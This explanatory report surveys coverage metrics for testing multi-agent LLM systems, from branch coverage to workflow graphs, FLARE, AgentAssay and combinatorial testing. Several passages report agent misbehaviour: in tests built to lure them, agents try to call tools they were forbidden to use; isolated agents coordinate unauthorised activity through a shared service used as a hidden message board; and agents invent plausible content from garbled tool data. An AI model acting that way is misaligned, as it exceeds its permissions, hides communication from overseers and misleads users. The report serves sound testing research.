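# Coverage metrics for testing collectives of AI agents

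## What does coverage measure in software, and why does it not carry over to agent collectives?

In software testing, coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. If a program's tests reach 80% branch coverage, they have together taken four out of every five of its branches. Programmers have used such figures since the 1970s, and common development tools compute them automatically. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as which tool to call or whom to message. An agent collective is a set of AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. People who test collectives would like a figure comparable to branch coverage but have not yet agreed on one.

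In the simplest case, a test is one input on which the tester executes the program, and a set of tests is a suite. The oracle is whatever decides whether each execution went right or wrong. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that some oracles are much harder to build than others. Noticing a crash is trivial, but the easiest way to check a file system in full is to compare it with another file system that already works. A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is wrong behaviour in an execution. A program can contain a fault for years without failing because no input has yet triggered it. To find out what a suite can catch, testers sometimes add a fault on purpose, called a seeded fault. When the fault is in program code, the altered version is called a mutant. The suite catches the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it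 than on the original.

### A program with two if-statements

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation engineers, use a tiny program to compare kinds of coverage. With the variables renamed, it takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and does the following:

- Line 1: if *a* is greater than 1 and *b* equals 0, divide *c* by *a*.
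- Line 2: if *c* equals 2 or *b* is greater than 1, add 1 to *c*.

The program has four statements, namely two if-checks and two calculations. Each check can come out true or false, which makes four branches. A path is a complete route from start to end, and two checks with two outcomes each give four paths. Coverage grows as follows when a tester adds one test at a time:

| Test added | Result | Statements | Branches | Paths |
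|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 6 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 5 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

One test is enough for full statement coverage, and two are enough for full branch coverage. But those two tests never run the division without the addition, or the addition without the division, so half the paths remain untested. Ten such if-statements in a row have 20 branches but up to 1,024 paths. A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, which is why Zhu, Hall and May, in their 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, judge path coverage too strong a requirement for most programs.

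Even full path coverage guarantees little. Suppose "and" is changed to "or" in line 1. All four tests in the table give the same results as before, so a suite with 100% on every count misses the fault. The input *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 6 exposes it, since the correct program returns 6 and the faulty version returns 3. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the aviation standard DO-178B requires for the most critical airborne software, also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. For line 1, this means including a test in which *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is not 0, which the table lacks. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) is the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on this family of standards.

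### The general form and its uses

All these figures have one form. Let *D* be the finite set of items that count, such as all the branches of a program, and let *E*(*t*) be the items that test *t* exercises. For a suite of *n* tests,

coverage = |*E*(*t*₁) ∪ *E*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*t*ₙ)| / |*D*|,

that is, the number of items that at least one test has exercised, divided by the number of items defined. The set *D* is the denominator. It is not always clean, even in code. A program can contain dead code, which no input will ever reach, and Zhu and colleagues note that no general procedure can tell whether a given statement is dead. A suite may therefore be stuck at 97% with nobody able to say whether the last 3% is a gap in the tests. Still, a tool can read *D* off the program text before the first test runs, and this convenience is easy to overlook until it is gone.

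Engineers use coverage to find untested parts of a program. In the aviation process that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, engineers write tests from the requirements and then check which code those tests never reached. That code may indicate a missing requirement or a function that nobody intended. Engineers also use coverage to guide test generation. A generator randomly alters existing inputs, keeps those that increase coverage, and alters them again.

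The remaining use of coverage is to decide when to stop testing, and only in this use does coverage become a claim of sufficiency. An adequacy criterion is a rule for when a suite counts as sufficient, and any coverage figure becomes one once somebody sets a threshold. Groce and colleagues put "Can I stop testing?" first in their list of questions people want answered about a suite. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart wanted a criterion so strong that a program that passed an adequate suite would have no errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets the conditions for this. Testers use approximations instead, and how well any of them predicts the detection of real faults is disputed.

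*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) insists that a coverage measure needs two properties to serve even as an approximation: adding tests must never lower coverage, and the order of the tests must not matter. The formula above has both, because adding to a union of sets never shrinks it and the order of the sets doesn't change it. The paper criticizes Neural Coverage, which scores a test suite by how widely the outputs of a neural network's units vary. This score can fall when tests are added. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one unit, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

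Neural Coverage's designers had proposed fixing this by updating the score only when it rises. This restores the first property but loses the second, because the score then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. They also object that the measure has no upper bound. A generator can use an unbounded score to look for more varied tests, but the score can't show that testing is complete.

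### What changes when the system consists of agents

Code coverage is clearly worth measuring for the ordinary code in agents. This code, called the harness, surrounds the model and manages its context, executes its tool calls and enforces its permissions. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers' own tests exercise ten widely used open-source agent systems. On average, the tests reached 49.48% of the lines and 36.84% of the branches. The researchers then deliberately added faults to the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, and the tests caught 33.60% of them. Line coverage of that part ranged from 5.39% in one system to 92.83% in another. The researchers also built a test generator for that part, which found 122 bugs in current versions, 88 of them previously unknown.

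Code coverage cannot count an agent's behaviours. The branch of a harness that passes the model's request on to a tool may run whether the request is to read a file or to delete it. The model's weights and its prompt determine which request it makes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, gives this as the basic difference from conventional software, in which explicit control logic determines what the program does. A tester can list the branches of a harness but has no tool for listing the decisions a language model might make in response to a prompt. In a collective, much of each agent's prompt is text that other agents have just written.

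A further difficulty is that an agent's output for a given input is a sample from a probability distribution, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it. Messages between agents can also drift in meaning over several rounds with no obvious error at any one step. A run is one execution of the whole collective in a test environment, from a defined start to a defined end. Its scenario specifies which agents take part, how many there are, what tasks they have and what environment they are in. Two runs of the same scenario can go differently, so *E*(*t*) in the formula is no longer a fixed set. Coverage of a stored record of runs still has both of the properties above, but a tester who repeats the suite without changing anything may get a lower figure.

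Exercising an item once is also weaker evidence in an agent collective than in ordinary software. If two agents mishandle a certain handover in one run out of twenty, a single run will mark that handover as covered but has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The test oracle, which decides whether a result is correct, is also harder to define. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request to an agent may have several acceptable answers, so correctness becomes a property of a distribution of outputs.

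Collectives can also have emergent failures, which no agent shows when tested alone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a simple kind. Each agent withdraws from a shared reserve to meet its own current demand, and when several agents do this, too little is left for the group.

In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a professor's agent had to arrange a 30-minute meeting with the agents of one, three, five or seven teaching assistants. All the agents were honest, and a single agent with everybody's calendar could have solved the problem. In one configuration, the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4. The professor's agent held a separate conversation with each assistant's agent and could not see its other conversations while replying. It succeeded in 70% of runs with one assistant and in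 none with three or more. Some runs went on indefinitely without agreement, and in others the assistants ended up with different times for the same meeting. When each agent instead kept all its conversations in one shared context, with the same models, success with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

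In the example of the meeting with two different times, each assistant's calendar is in order, and so is each conversation when read by itself. An oracle has to compare several calendars to notice the failure, and a list of coverage items drawn up agent by agent has no entry for it. Software testing has a milder form of this problem. Elaine Weyuker proposed a set of axioms of test adequacy in 1986, which Zhu and colleagues review, and one of them is that adequate testing of a program's components does not imply adequate testing of the program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the corresponding point about safety. Agents that are safe individually need not form a safe system, and the failures often take time to emerge and spread. The paper recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, but this does not establish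 how much testing is enough.

### Declared workflows and open populations

Ordinary coverage applies better to some kinds of agent collective than to others. In a workflow, a developer declares in advance which agents exist, what role each has, which tools it may use and which agents it may hand work to. Because this list is finite, coverage can be measured as the share of its items that tests exercise. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), for instance, derives 403 such items from ten workflows.

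An open population has no such list. Its members may have different owners, they come and go, and links between them form while the system is running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses agents with separate tasks that became connected through an unauthorised message board. Suppose a tester counts every possible one-way link between agents as an item. Ten agents have 90 such links. If the tests have exercised all 90 and an eleventh agent joins, there are 110 links, and coverage falls from 100% to 82% even though the earlier tests still count. The rule that coverage never falls depends on a fixed denominator, which an open population does not have.

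Huo and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no widely accepted standard exists for judging whether testing is adequate, even for single agents. Practitioners rely instead on unusual cases they happen to think of, samples of recorded runs, clusters of similar user requests, or a failure rate they will tolerate. They make these judgements project by project, so there is no common basis for comparing one team's testing with another's. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that their quality assurance consists mainly of checking basic functions and restricting high-risk actions.

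New coverage criteria are appearing, but most address only part of the problem. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) measure how well a test suite for machine-written code covers the requirements stated in the prompt. They report that tests generated using this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes a metric for an agent's skills. Both metrics count items that belong to a single prompt or a single agent, so neither would include a case where agents book the same meeting at two different times.

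## Can tests be measured against the agents, tools and messages that a system declares?

A coverage measure can use the items that a workflow declares, such as its agents, tools and messages, as its denominator. Researchers listed such items for an older kind of agent long before language models could act as agents, and they found that some of the lists grow far too long to test in full.

### Plans, protocols and paths

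The older agents follow written rules. In the belief–desire–intention (BDI) design, a programmer gives the agent several plans for each goal. The agent picks a plan whose conditions hold and carries out its steps, picking further plans for any smaller goals that arise. If a plan fails, it tries another for the same goal. *Automated Test Case Generation for BDI Agents* (Low, Chen and Rönnquist, 1999) defines coverage criteria that count plans and the steps inside them. *Test Coverage Criteria for Agent Interaction Testing* (Miller, Padgham and Thangarajah, 2011) defines criteria for conversations between agents, based on a protocol that specifies which message may follow which. Some of these criteria count only what the protocol allows, and others also count the plans that send and receive the messages.

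The number of tests needed for full coverage depends heavily on whether they must cover single steps or whole routes through the program. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the routes. One of their examples has goals nested three levels deep, with two plans for each goal. Each plan at the top two levels contains two smaller goals, with an action before, between and after them. Each plan at the lowest level consists of one action. In total there are 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and every action can succeed or fail.

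Suppose first that the agent gives up on a goal as soon as one plan fails. A goal at the lowest level can then succeed in two ways and fail in two ways. A plan one level up can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways and fail in 13, depending on which step fails and what happened before it. The top goal has 128 successful and 614 failing executions, few enough for a patient tester to run.

If the agent can try the other plan when the first one fails, a goal at the lowest level can succeed in four ways, because either plan may work at once or after the other has failed. At the middle level, the number of successful executions rises from 8 to 1,024. At the top level, there are about 6.3 trillion successful executions and 18.2 trillion failing ones. The program is the same length as before, and only the rule for handling failure has changed. At a thousand tests a second, running every execution once would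 take nearly 800 years.

Winikoff's later paper, *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), repeats the analysis for the all-edges criterion, the counterpart of branch coverage, and finds that it takes far fewer tests than covering all paths. The number of paths multiplies as a program grows, while each new edge adds only one to the number of edges. In a suite without superfluous tests, each test covers at least one edge that no other test covers, so the suite never needs more tests than the program has edges, which is a few hundred in the example above. A criterion for agents that retry after failures, as language-model agents commonly do, therefore has to count single links rather than whole paths if 100% coverage is to be achievable, even though many combinations may remain untested, as in the program with two if-statements.

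### A workflow as a graph

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, which Nafiseh Kahani and Mojtaba Bagherzadeh published in May 2026, applies this kind of counting to language-model agents. A program reads the workflow's source code and builds what they call a typed coordination graph,

*G* = (*V*_A, *V*_T, *E*_allow, *E*_restrict, *E*_del).

*V*_A is the set of agents and *V*_T the set of tools. Edges in *E*_allow connect an agent to a tool it may use, those in *E*_restrict to a tool it must not use, and those in *E*_del to another agent it may hand work to. An agent counts only if the workflow can reach it from the starting agent. If the declaration neither allows nor forbids an agent to use a tool, that pair yields no item.

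Each of the four criteria has a different denominator: the number of agents, allowed tools, forbidden tools or handovers. The running example is an airline's customer-service workflow from OpenAI's public code examples. A triage agent receives every request and passes it on. A second agent answers common questions with a lookup tool, and a third changes seats with a seat-update tool. Both hand the conversation back to the triage agent when they finish. Each of the 2 tools is allowed to one agent and forbidden to the other two, so there are 2 allowed and 4 forbidden agent-tool pairs. With the 3 agents and 4 handovers, that makes 13 items.

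A single conversation could cover nine of the 13. A passenger asks about baggage and then wants another seat, so the triage agent hands over to the question agent, takes the conversation back, hands it to the seat agent and takes it back again. Handovers run in both directions, so the number of possible paths is unlimited, but a test suite needs to cover only four links. It could do that without testing a passenger who changes their mind halfway through.

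The graph determines what the tests must cover, and a language model writes the tests. For each item, the model writes a customer message meant to trigger it without naming the agent or the tool. The workflow then runs on this message, and a recorder checks mechanically whether the expected call or handover took place. If it did not, the model rewrites the message based on what happened, for up to five attempts in total. In one workflow, the target was a handover from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages failed because the general assistant answered them itself, twice in Spanish. The fourth was a request for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could give one, and it produced the handover.

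Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows:

| Item | Customer-service example | Ten workflows | Observed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that the workflow can reach | 3 | 49 | – |
| Tool allowed to an agent | 2 | 65 | 45 (69.2%) |
| Tool forbidden to an agent | 4 | 248 | 23 (9.3%) |
| Handover between two agents | 4 | 41 | 31 (75.6%) |
| Total | 13 | 403 | |

These figures come from the paper's results tables. The abstract instead gives 54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 handovers. The abstract and the tables both report 403 items overall, but only the totals in the tables add up to that number.

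The tests easily reached items close to the starting agent. In the four workflows where every allowed tool was at most one handover away, they covered all seven allowed tools. Most of the items they missed were tools and agents further down the chain, or agents whose roles overlapped, so that another agent did the work. One workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 allowed tools that the tests missed. Many of these were handovers that the extraction program had listed as tools and that the test rig could not call, so no test could cover them, as with dead code in ordinary programs. Without that workflow, coverage of allowed tools rises from 69% to 78%.

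The pooled total of 403 items also does not show how unequal the workflows are. The largest has 12 agents and 12 tools. Each tool belongs to one agent and is therefore forbidden to the other 11, which makes 132 forbidden pairs. This workflow contributes 167 of the 403 items. In such a design, the number of forbidden pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so a single figure for a large workflow would mostly reflect its forbidden pairs.

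These results all come from single runs with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and with dummy tools that recorded each call but did no work. Kahani and Bagherzadeh present them as a demonstration of feasibility, which is fair. The evaluation took about 11 hours, nearly half of it on the largest workflow.

### When covering an item is bad news

The figure of 23 out of 248 forbidden tools uses a narrower criterion than the paper's definition of coverage. The paper defines a forbidden pair as covered when a run leaves explicit evidence that the restriction came into play, such as a blocked call, a refusal or a redirection. The absence of a call is not enough, because an agent that was never prompted to use the tool wouldn't call it either. In the experiments, the model writes a message meant to get the agent to use the forbidden tool, and the pair counts only if the agent tries to call it.

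The result is a count of 23 restrictions that agents tried to break. Developers get a concrete message that triggers each violation, which is useful, but the count does not measure coverage. A workflow scores zero if its agents never try to break the restrictions under test, or if no test exercises those restrictions at all. Four of the ten workflows scored zero, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh rightly warn that this does not guarantee safety.

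The customer-service workflow, one of the four, has a reported coverage of 0 of 4. In the test meant to lure the seat agent into calling the lookup tool, the triage agent, which is also forbidden to use that tool, tried to call it. The attempt did not count because each test could count only towards the pair it targeted. If every run counted towards every item, as in the general formula for coverage, the figure would be 1 of 4.

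*Skill Coverage* counts such items more cleanly. A skill here is a file of written instructions for one kind of task, which different agents can reuse. A language model extracts the instructions, human auditors correct them, and each ends up in the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". For example, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use the spreadsheet's own formulas. This instruction counts as covered as soon as the agent adds calculated values in a run, and whether it uses formulas determines only if the result is a pass or a fail.

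Separating the condition from the required behaviour would also fix the criterion for forbidden tools. The condition would be that the triage agent receives a customer's request that the seat-update tool could fulfil, and the required behaviour would be that the agent does not call the tool. A run in which it hands the request to the seat agent would then cover the item and pass. Coverage would stay at zero until the workflow was tested, and could reach 100% if the workflow behaved correctly.

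The study's 202 skills, from 87 benchmark tasks, yielded 4,283 instructions. Average coverage of these instructions ranged from 38.66% to 45.51% across five combinations of agent software and model. Even successful runs covered only 50% to 61%, since an agent often finishes a task with a small part of the skill. Coverage and success also ranked the combinations differently, as the one that solved the fewest tasks (33%) covered more instructions than one that solved 53%.

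Because the conditions are written in ordinary language, another language model has to judge whether a run met them. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 88.58% of 359 sampled cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 98.05%. The five combinations are within seven percentage points of one another, so modest differences in how the judge treats each one could change their order. Such differences are much less likely to overturn the finding that more than half of the instructions remain untested.

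### FLARE and the role of the oracle

The methods above take their items from something a developer wrote down. FLARE, a testing tool from April 2026, has a language model fill in what the developer left unsaid. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, built it for applications based on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the source code, the agents' prompts and the rules of the framework. From these it writes a specification of what each agent should produce, which tools it should call, which agents depend on which, and when the work should end.
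2. A language model also writes the denominators. For each agent it lists the distinct tasks that follow from the prompt and the tools, plus three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, continuing to talk after the work is finished, and drifting away from the assigned task. For the application as a whole, it lists the legal paths, meaning the orders in which the agents may act.
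3. The tool runs the application many times with small changes. It leaves the user's task alone, because a new task would invalidate the specification. Instead it changes an agent's underlying model or its temperature, a setting for how random the output is. If the agents may speak in any order, it also varies the initial order. Changes that increase coverage become more likely to recur.
4. After each run, a language model reads the log and matches it to the listed behaviours and legal paths. It merges consecutive turns by the same agent and ignores the order of steps that do not depend on each other.
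5. One more agent compares a shortened log with the specification and reports violations, and a second agent reviews the reports.

One of the tested applications makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. It has one legal path if the agents speak in a fixed order and two if they may speak freely, because the voice and the pictures can come in either order. One good run completely covers an application with a single legal path. Such an application can only score 0% or 100%, so one run can sharply change an average over a few applications.

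On 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code, FLARE covered 96.9% of the legal paths (inter-agent coverage) and 91.1% of the listed behaviours (intra-agent coverage). It reported 5 crashes and 56 functional failures, in which the application kept running but did something wrong. In one functional failure, a prompt called for an analysis of property in Rome and the agent processed data for Milan. Of the 56 functional failures, 25 involved agents failing at their own task, 16 involved a misused or omitted tool, and 4 involved agents acting in the wrong order. In the other 11, the application stopped too early or not at all.

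Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three existing tools. One was LLM-Fuzzer, which is designed to provoke harmful output from language models and which they adapted to vary the user's request. It had the highest intra-agent coverage of the three at 90.1%, one percentage point less than FLARE. But it reported only six failures, all of them crashes, while FLARE reported 61. The small difference in coverage can hardly explain why FLARE found so many more failures.

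The oracle must explain much of this result. FLARE uses agents to check the log for wrong behaviour, whereas the other three tools detect only crashes. LLM-Fuzzer found six crashes, the only kind of failure both tools could detect, and FLARE found five. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether FLARE's tests provoke more functional failures. Finding out would require running FLARE's two judging agents on LLM-Fuzzer's logs, an experiment that Hui and colleagues do not report.

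In the video application, FLARE probably did better than LLM-Fuzzer because it detected a failure that ordinary tests can trigger. The application's director has to speak twice in a row, once to make the video and once to end the work, but the configuration forbids any agent to do so, and the application gets stuck in a loop. Both tools reached 100% inter-agent coverage on this application, but only FLARE reported a failure to terminate. Some of the other functional failures may owe more to FLARE's tests, since changing the model or temperature can itself make an application fail. But a failure that appears only after such a change occurs in a configuration that the developer did not choose.

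The behaviour list also fails to separate good test suites from bad ones. Excluding the three kinds of misbehaviour, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered 100% of it. Hui and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of current applications, whose agents often have a single task that any ordinary run exercises. The two tools differ only in their coverage of the misbehaviours, which have the same defect as the forbidden tools. An application without faults can never reach 100%, because "continues to talk after the work is finished" is covered only when an agent does so.

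The figures also depend on the language model used. When Hui and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, and intra-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6%. (The 91.4% comes from the paper's tables; the abstract gives 91.1%.) The number of functional failures rose from 56 to 67. Changing the model affected the behaviour lists, the coverage judgements and the oracle at once, so no one can tell which of them changed the figures. Human reviewers had found 61 of the 64 parts of the original specifications correct. The paper reports no comparable check of the behaviour lists or of the failures, which rest on agreement between two model-driven agents.

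A purely mechanical oracle has a different weakness in that it can accept false answers. In a small experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in the customer-service workflow return garbled data. Their check required that the agent call the tool, that the run not crash, and that the reply be nontrivial and contain no raw error message. Both tests passed, although the agent sometimes invented plausible content from the garbled data.

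### What code coverage adds

In the ordinary code around the model, researchers can distinguish faults that tests never execute from faults that tests execute but fail to detect. Xiong and colleagues did this in their October 2026 study for the seeded faults, or mutants, that developers' tests missed. The tests never executed 38.36% of all the mutants and executed another 25.92% without detecting them. Better coverage alone would therefore not have revealed about two in five of the missed faults.

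In the code that depends on the model's output, the tests reached on average 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches. Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions from this code and sorted them by purpose. Tests had exercised every outcome for 63 of the 165 decisions that handle tool calls (38%). Decisions that control the orchestration of agents, the code most specific to collectives, had the lowest share of any group, at 14 of 98 (14%), and tests had not touched 62 of the 98 at all. The researchers suggest that tool calls are easy to imitate in a test because they have an explicit format. Orchestration depends on what several components have done so far, so a tester first has to reconstruct that history.

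### Denominators that have to be estimated

Sometimes the declaration gives no usable list, and the tester has to estimate one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a score for an agent that combines five coverage measures. Three cover things that can be listed: the agent's tools, the extreme values of the tools' parameters, and the language models the agent should support. The other two cover the paths the agent takes and the states it passes through, which nobody can list in full.

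For paths, Bhardwaj offers two ways to find a denominator. If the developer has declared an orchestration graph, a program can enumerate its paths up to a fixed length. Otherwise he borrows a formula from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in an area. If the runs have shown *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

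When many paths have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. If a tester has observed 10 paths, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimated total is 14 and coverage is 10/14, or 71%. If one more run takes a new path, there are 11 observed paths, five of them seen once, and the estimated total rises to 17.25. Coverage falls to 64% even though the tester has learned something, which breaks the rule that additional tests must never lower coverage. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and shows that the effect fades as runs accumulate.

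The measure for states is 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of different states observed, after grouping similar ones, and λ is the number the tester expects. With 50 observed states, the score is 63% if the tester expected 50 and 86% if the tester expected 25. It never reaches 100%. The score may help a tester see whether exploration is slowing down, but it is not the share of possible states that were tested, because there is no defined list of them.

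The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the five measures, so a zero in one of them makes the whole score zero. A strong result on tools therefore can't hide a complete gap elsewhere, but the score also mixes exact shares with an estimate and a tester's expectation. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage goes with more detected faults and cites the paper's experiments as confirmation. The experiments report token counts, costs and response times for 5,250 runs, but no figure that relates coverage to faults. None of the five measures uses messages between two agents as the items to be covered.

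### Channels that nobody declared

Any list based on a declaration, however carefully compiled, can be incomplete because agents can influence one another through channels that the developer never wrote down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated unauthorised activity by using a shared software service as a message board.

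The graph of Kahani and Bagherzadeh has no edge for such a channel. Two agents with no declared handover between them yield no coverage item, so a suite can reach 100% on all four criteria even if the two exchange messages. Each step may look legitimate. One agent writes to a store that it is allowed to use, and another reads from the same store, which it is also allowed to use. Both allowed-tool items count as covered, but the list has no item for the route from the first agent through the store to the second.

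A tester could derive some of these routes from the declaration. One of the ten workflows has four agents, two tools and five permissions, so at least three of its agents must share a tool. If that tool stores what one agent writes and lets another read it, the three agents have six one-way routes between them, and none is among the workflow's 15 items. Adding such routes to the denominator would take little work, but tests with dummy tools could not exercise them, because a dummy that only records calls passes no data between agents. The tests would need tools that store data and that the agents share during a run.

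This remedy covers only the listed tools. Agents can also leave traces in places that no one thought of as tools, such as file names, error logs or the load on a shared machine. To find such channels, a tester has to watch what the agents do and record which agents influenced which others. Measures based on patterns of interaction start from the same kind of record. The record can show that a channel exists, but it can't show how many channels there are in total, which is the denominator that a coverage percentage needs. If testers counted only the channels that their runs had used, any set of runs, even a single run, would have 100% coverage.

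## Can the space of scenarios be divided into cells and ticked off?

A tester who cannot list every channel between agents can still list the conditions in which the agents will have to work. The general method is partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible scenarios into non-overlapping cells, runs at least one scenario from each, and reports the share of cells reached. Because the tester lists the cells, the denominator is finite and known before the first run, even for a population without a declared structure.

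One scenario can stand for its whole cell only if all the scenarios in the cell behave alike. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a cell homogeneous if the program succeeds on every input in it or fails on every one. When partition testing misses a failure, the cause is a mixed cell. The input the tester tried succeeded, but another input from the same cell later failed in use. Someone can always point out afterwards that a finer division would have separated the two inputs.

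Obtaining perfectly homogeneous cells is at least as hard as proving the program correct. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that classifies triangles. One cell holds the inputs for which "equilateral" is both the right answer and the program's answer. Another holds the inputs for which "equilateral" is right but the program prints "isosceles", and so on for every pair of answers. These cells are all homogeneous, but the program is correct exactly when every cell with two different answers is empty. A tester who finds no input for such a cell cannot tell whether it is empty or its inputs are just hard to find.

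Runs of the same scenario can differ in an agent collective, so a tester can assume at most that all scenarios in a cell have the same probability of failure. If that probability is one in five, the tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

### Cells built from situations

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, applied the idea to autonomous robots such as driverless delivery vehicles. A robot can fail in circumstances that its code does not refer to. If its software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, it may not respond sensibly to snow. Tests that exercise all of the code would not reveal this, nor would tests based on requirements that omit snow. Situation coverage therefore takes its items from the robot's surroundings.

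There are far too many road maps to list, so the worked example reduces each map to its junctions and allows roads to leave a junction in only four directions. Each direction either has a road or does not, and at least one must have a road, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The example then adds four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. The list has 15 + 4 = 19 items if the robot has to meet every junction shape and every kind of road user at least once, and 15 × 4 = 60 if it has to meet every kind of road user at every junction shape.

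Suppose the robot does not allow for the time a lorry needs to turn, and cuts across its path at a crossroads. The list of 60 requires the robot to meet a lorry at a crossroads at least once, but the list of 19 does not. Neither list specifies their directions of approach, speeds or timing. Alexander and colleagues concede that a tester could tick all 60 boxes and still miss the fault. They accept the list as a check on other testing but advise against relying on it alone.

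It also matters when the tester ticks a box. Before the run, the tester can see only that the map contains a crossroads and a lorry, but during the run they can check whether the robot and the lorry met there. Alexander and colleagues consider the check during the run more powerful, though it is harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance which maps will produce the meeting. The distinction is at least as important for agents that exchange messages. Two agents can take part in the same run without contacting each other or touching the same file, so the tester should tick the box for their interaction only when contact has been recorded.

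A grid always includes only some of the ways in which scenarios can differ. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a simulated drone that surveys a mine. Their grid has five axes with two values each: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle is in its way, whether it must fly near a wall, whether the mine is dark, and whether a person is present. That makes 2⁵ = 32 cells. A fuller description of the mine also includes airflow, dust, methane and the materials of the walls and floor, and yields thousands of combinations. A drone could pass in all 32 cells without ever flying through dust. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that possible situations are limitless and that choosing a few axes does not settle how much testing is enough.

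### Covering combinations without covering every cell

Each added factor multiplies the number of cells. Suppose a tester describes a collective by eight factors: the number of agents, the model they run on, the kind of task, the tools they may use, how they share memory, the order in which they act, the load on shared resources, and which tool breaks down. If each factor has four values, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 cells. At ten minutes a run, one run per cell would take about 15 months.

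Combinatorial testing, also known as *t*-way testing, requires only that every combination of values of any *t* factors occur in some run. For *t* = 2, the eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the denominator is 28 × 16 = 448. A single run covers 28 of the 448 combinations, one for each pair of factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a smaller example with two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols. Testing every combination would take eight configurations, but four are enough to cover every pair of values.

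The table below gives the figures for the collective with eight factors. The last column is a lower limit on the number of runs, and real suites often need more.

| Combinations that must occur | Number of items | Fewest runs that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 32 | 4 |
| Pairs | 448 | 16 |
| Triples | 3,584 | 64 |
| Four values | 17,920 | 256 |
| Six values | 114,688 | 4,096 |
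| All eight values (whole cells) | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a fault. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, an article by Kuhn and colleagues reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, reports that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the investigation. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared six studies of failures in different kinds of software, five with naturally occurring faults and one with seeded faults. The largest number of factors involved in any failure in each study ranged from four to six. Kacker and Kuhn write in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure that needed more than six. NIST now describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as effectively exhaustive, within reason, though its earlier summary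 called the data "certainly not conclusive".

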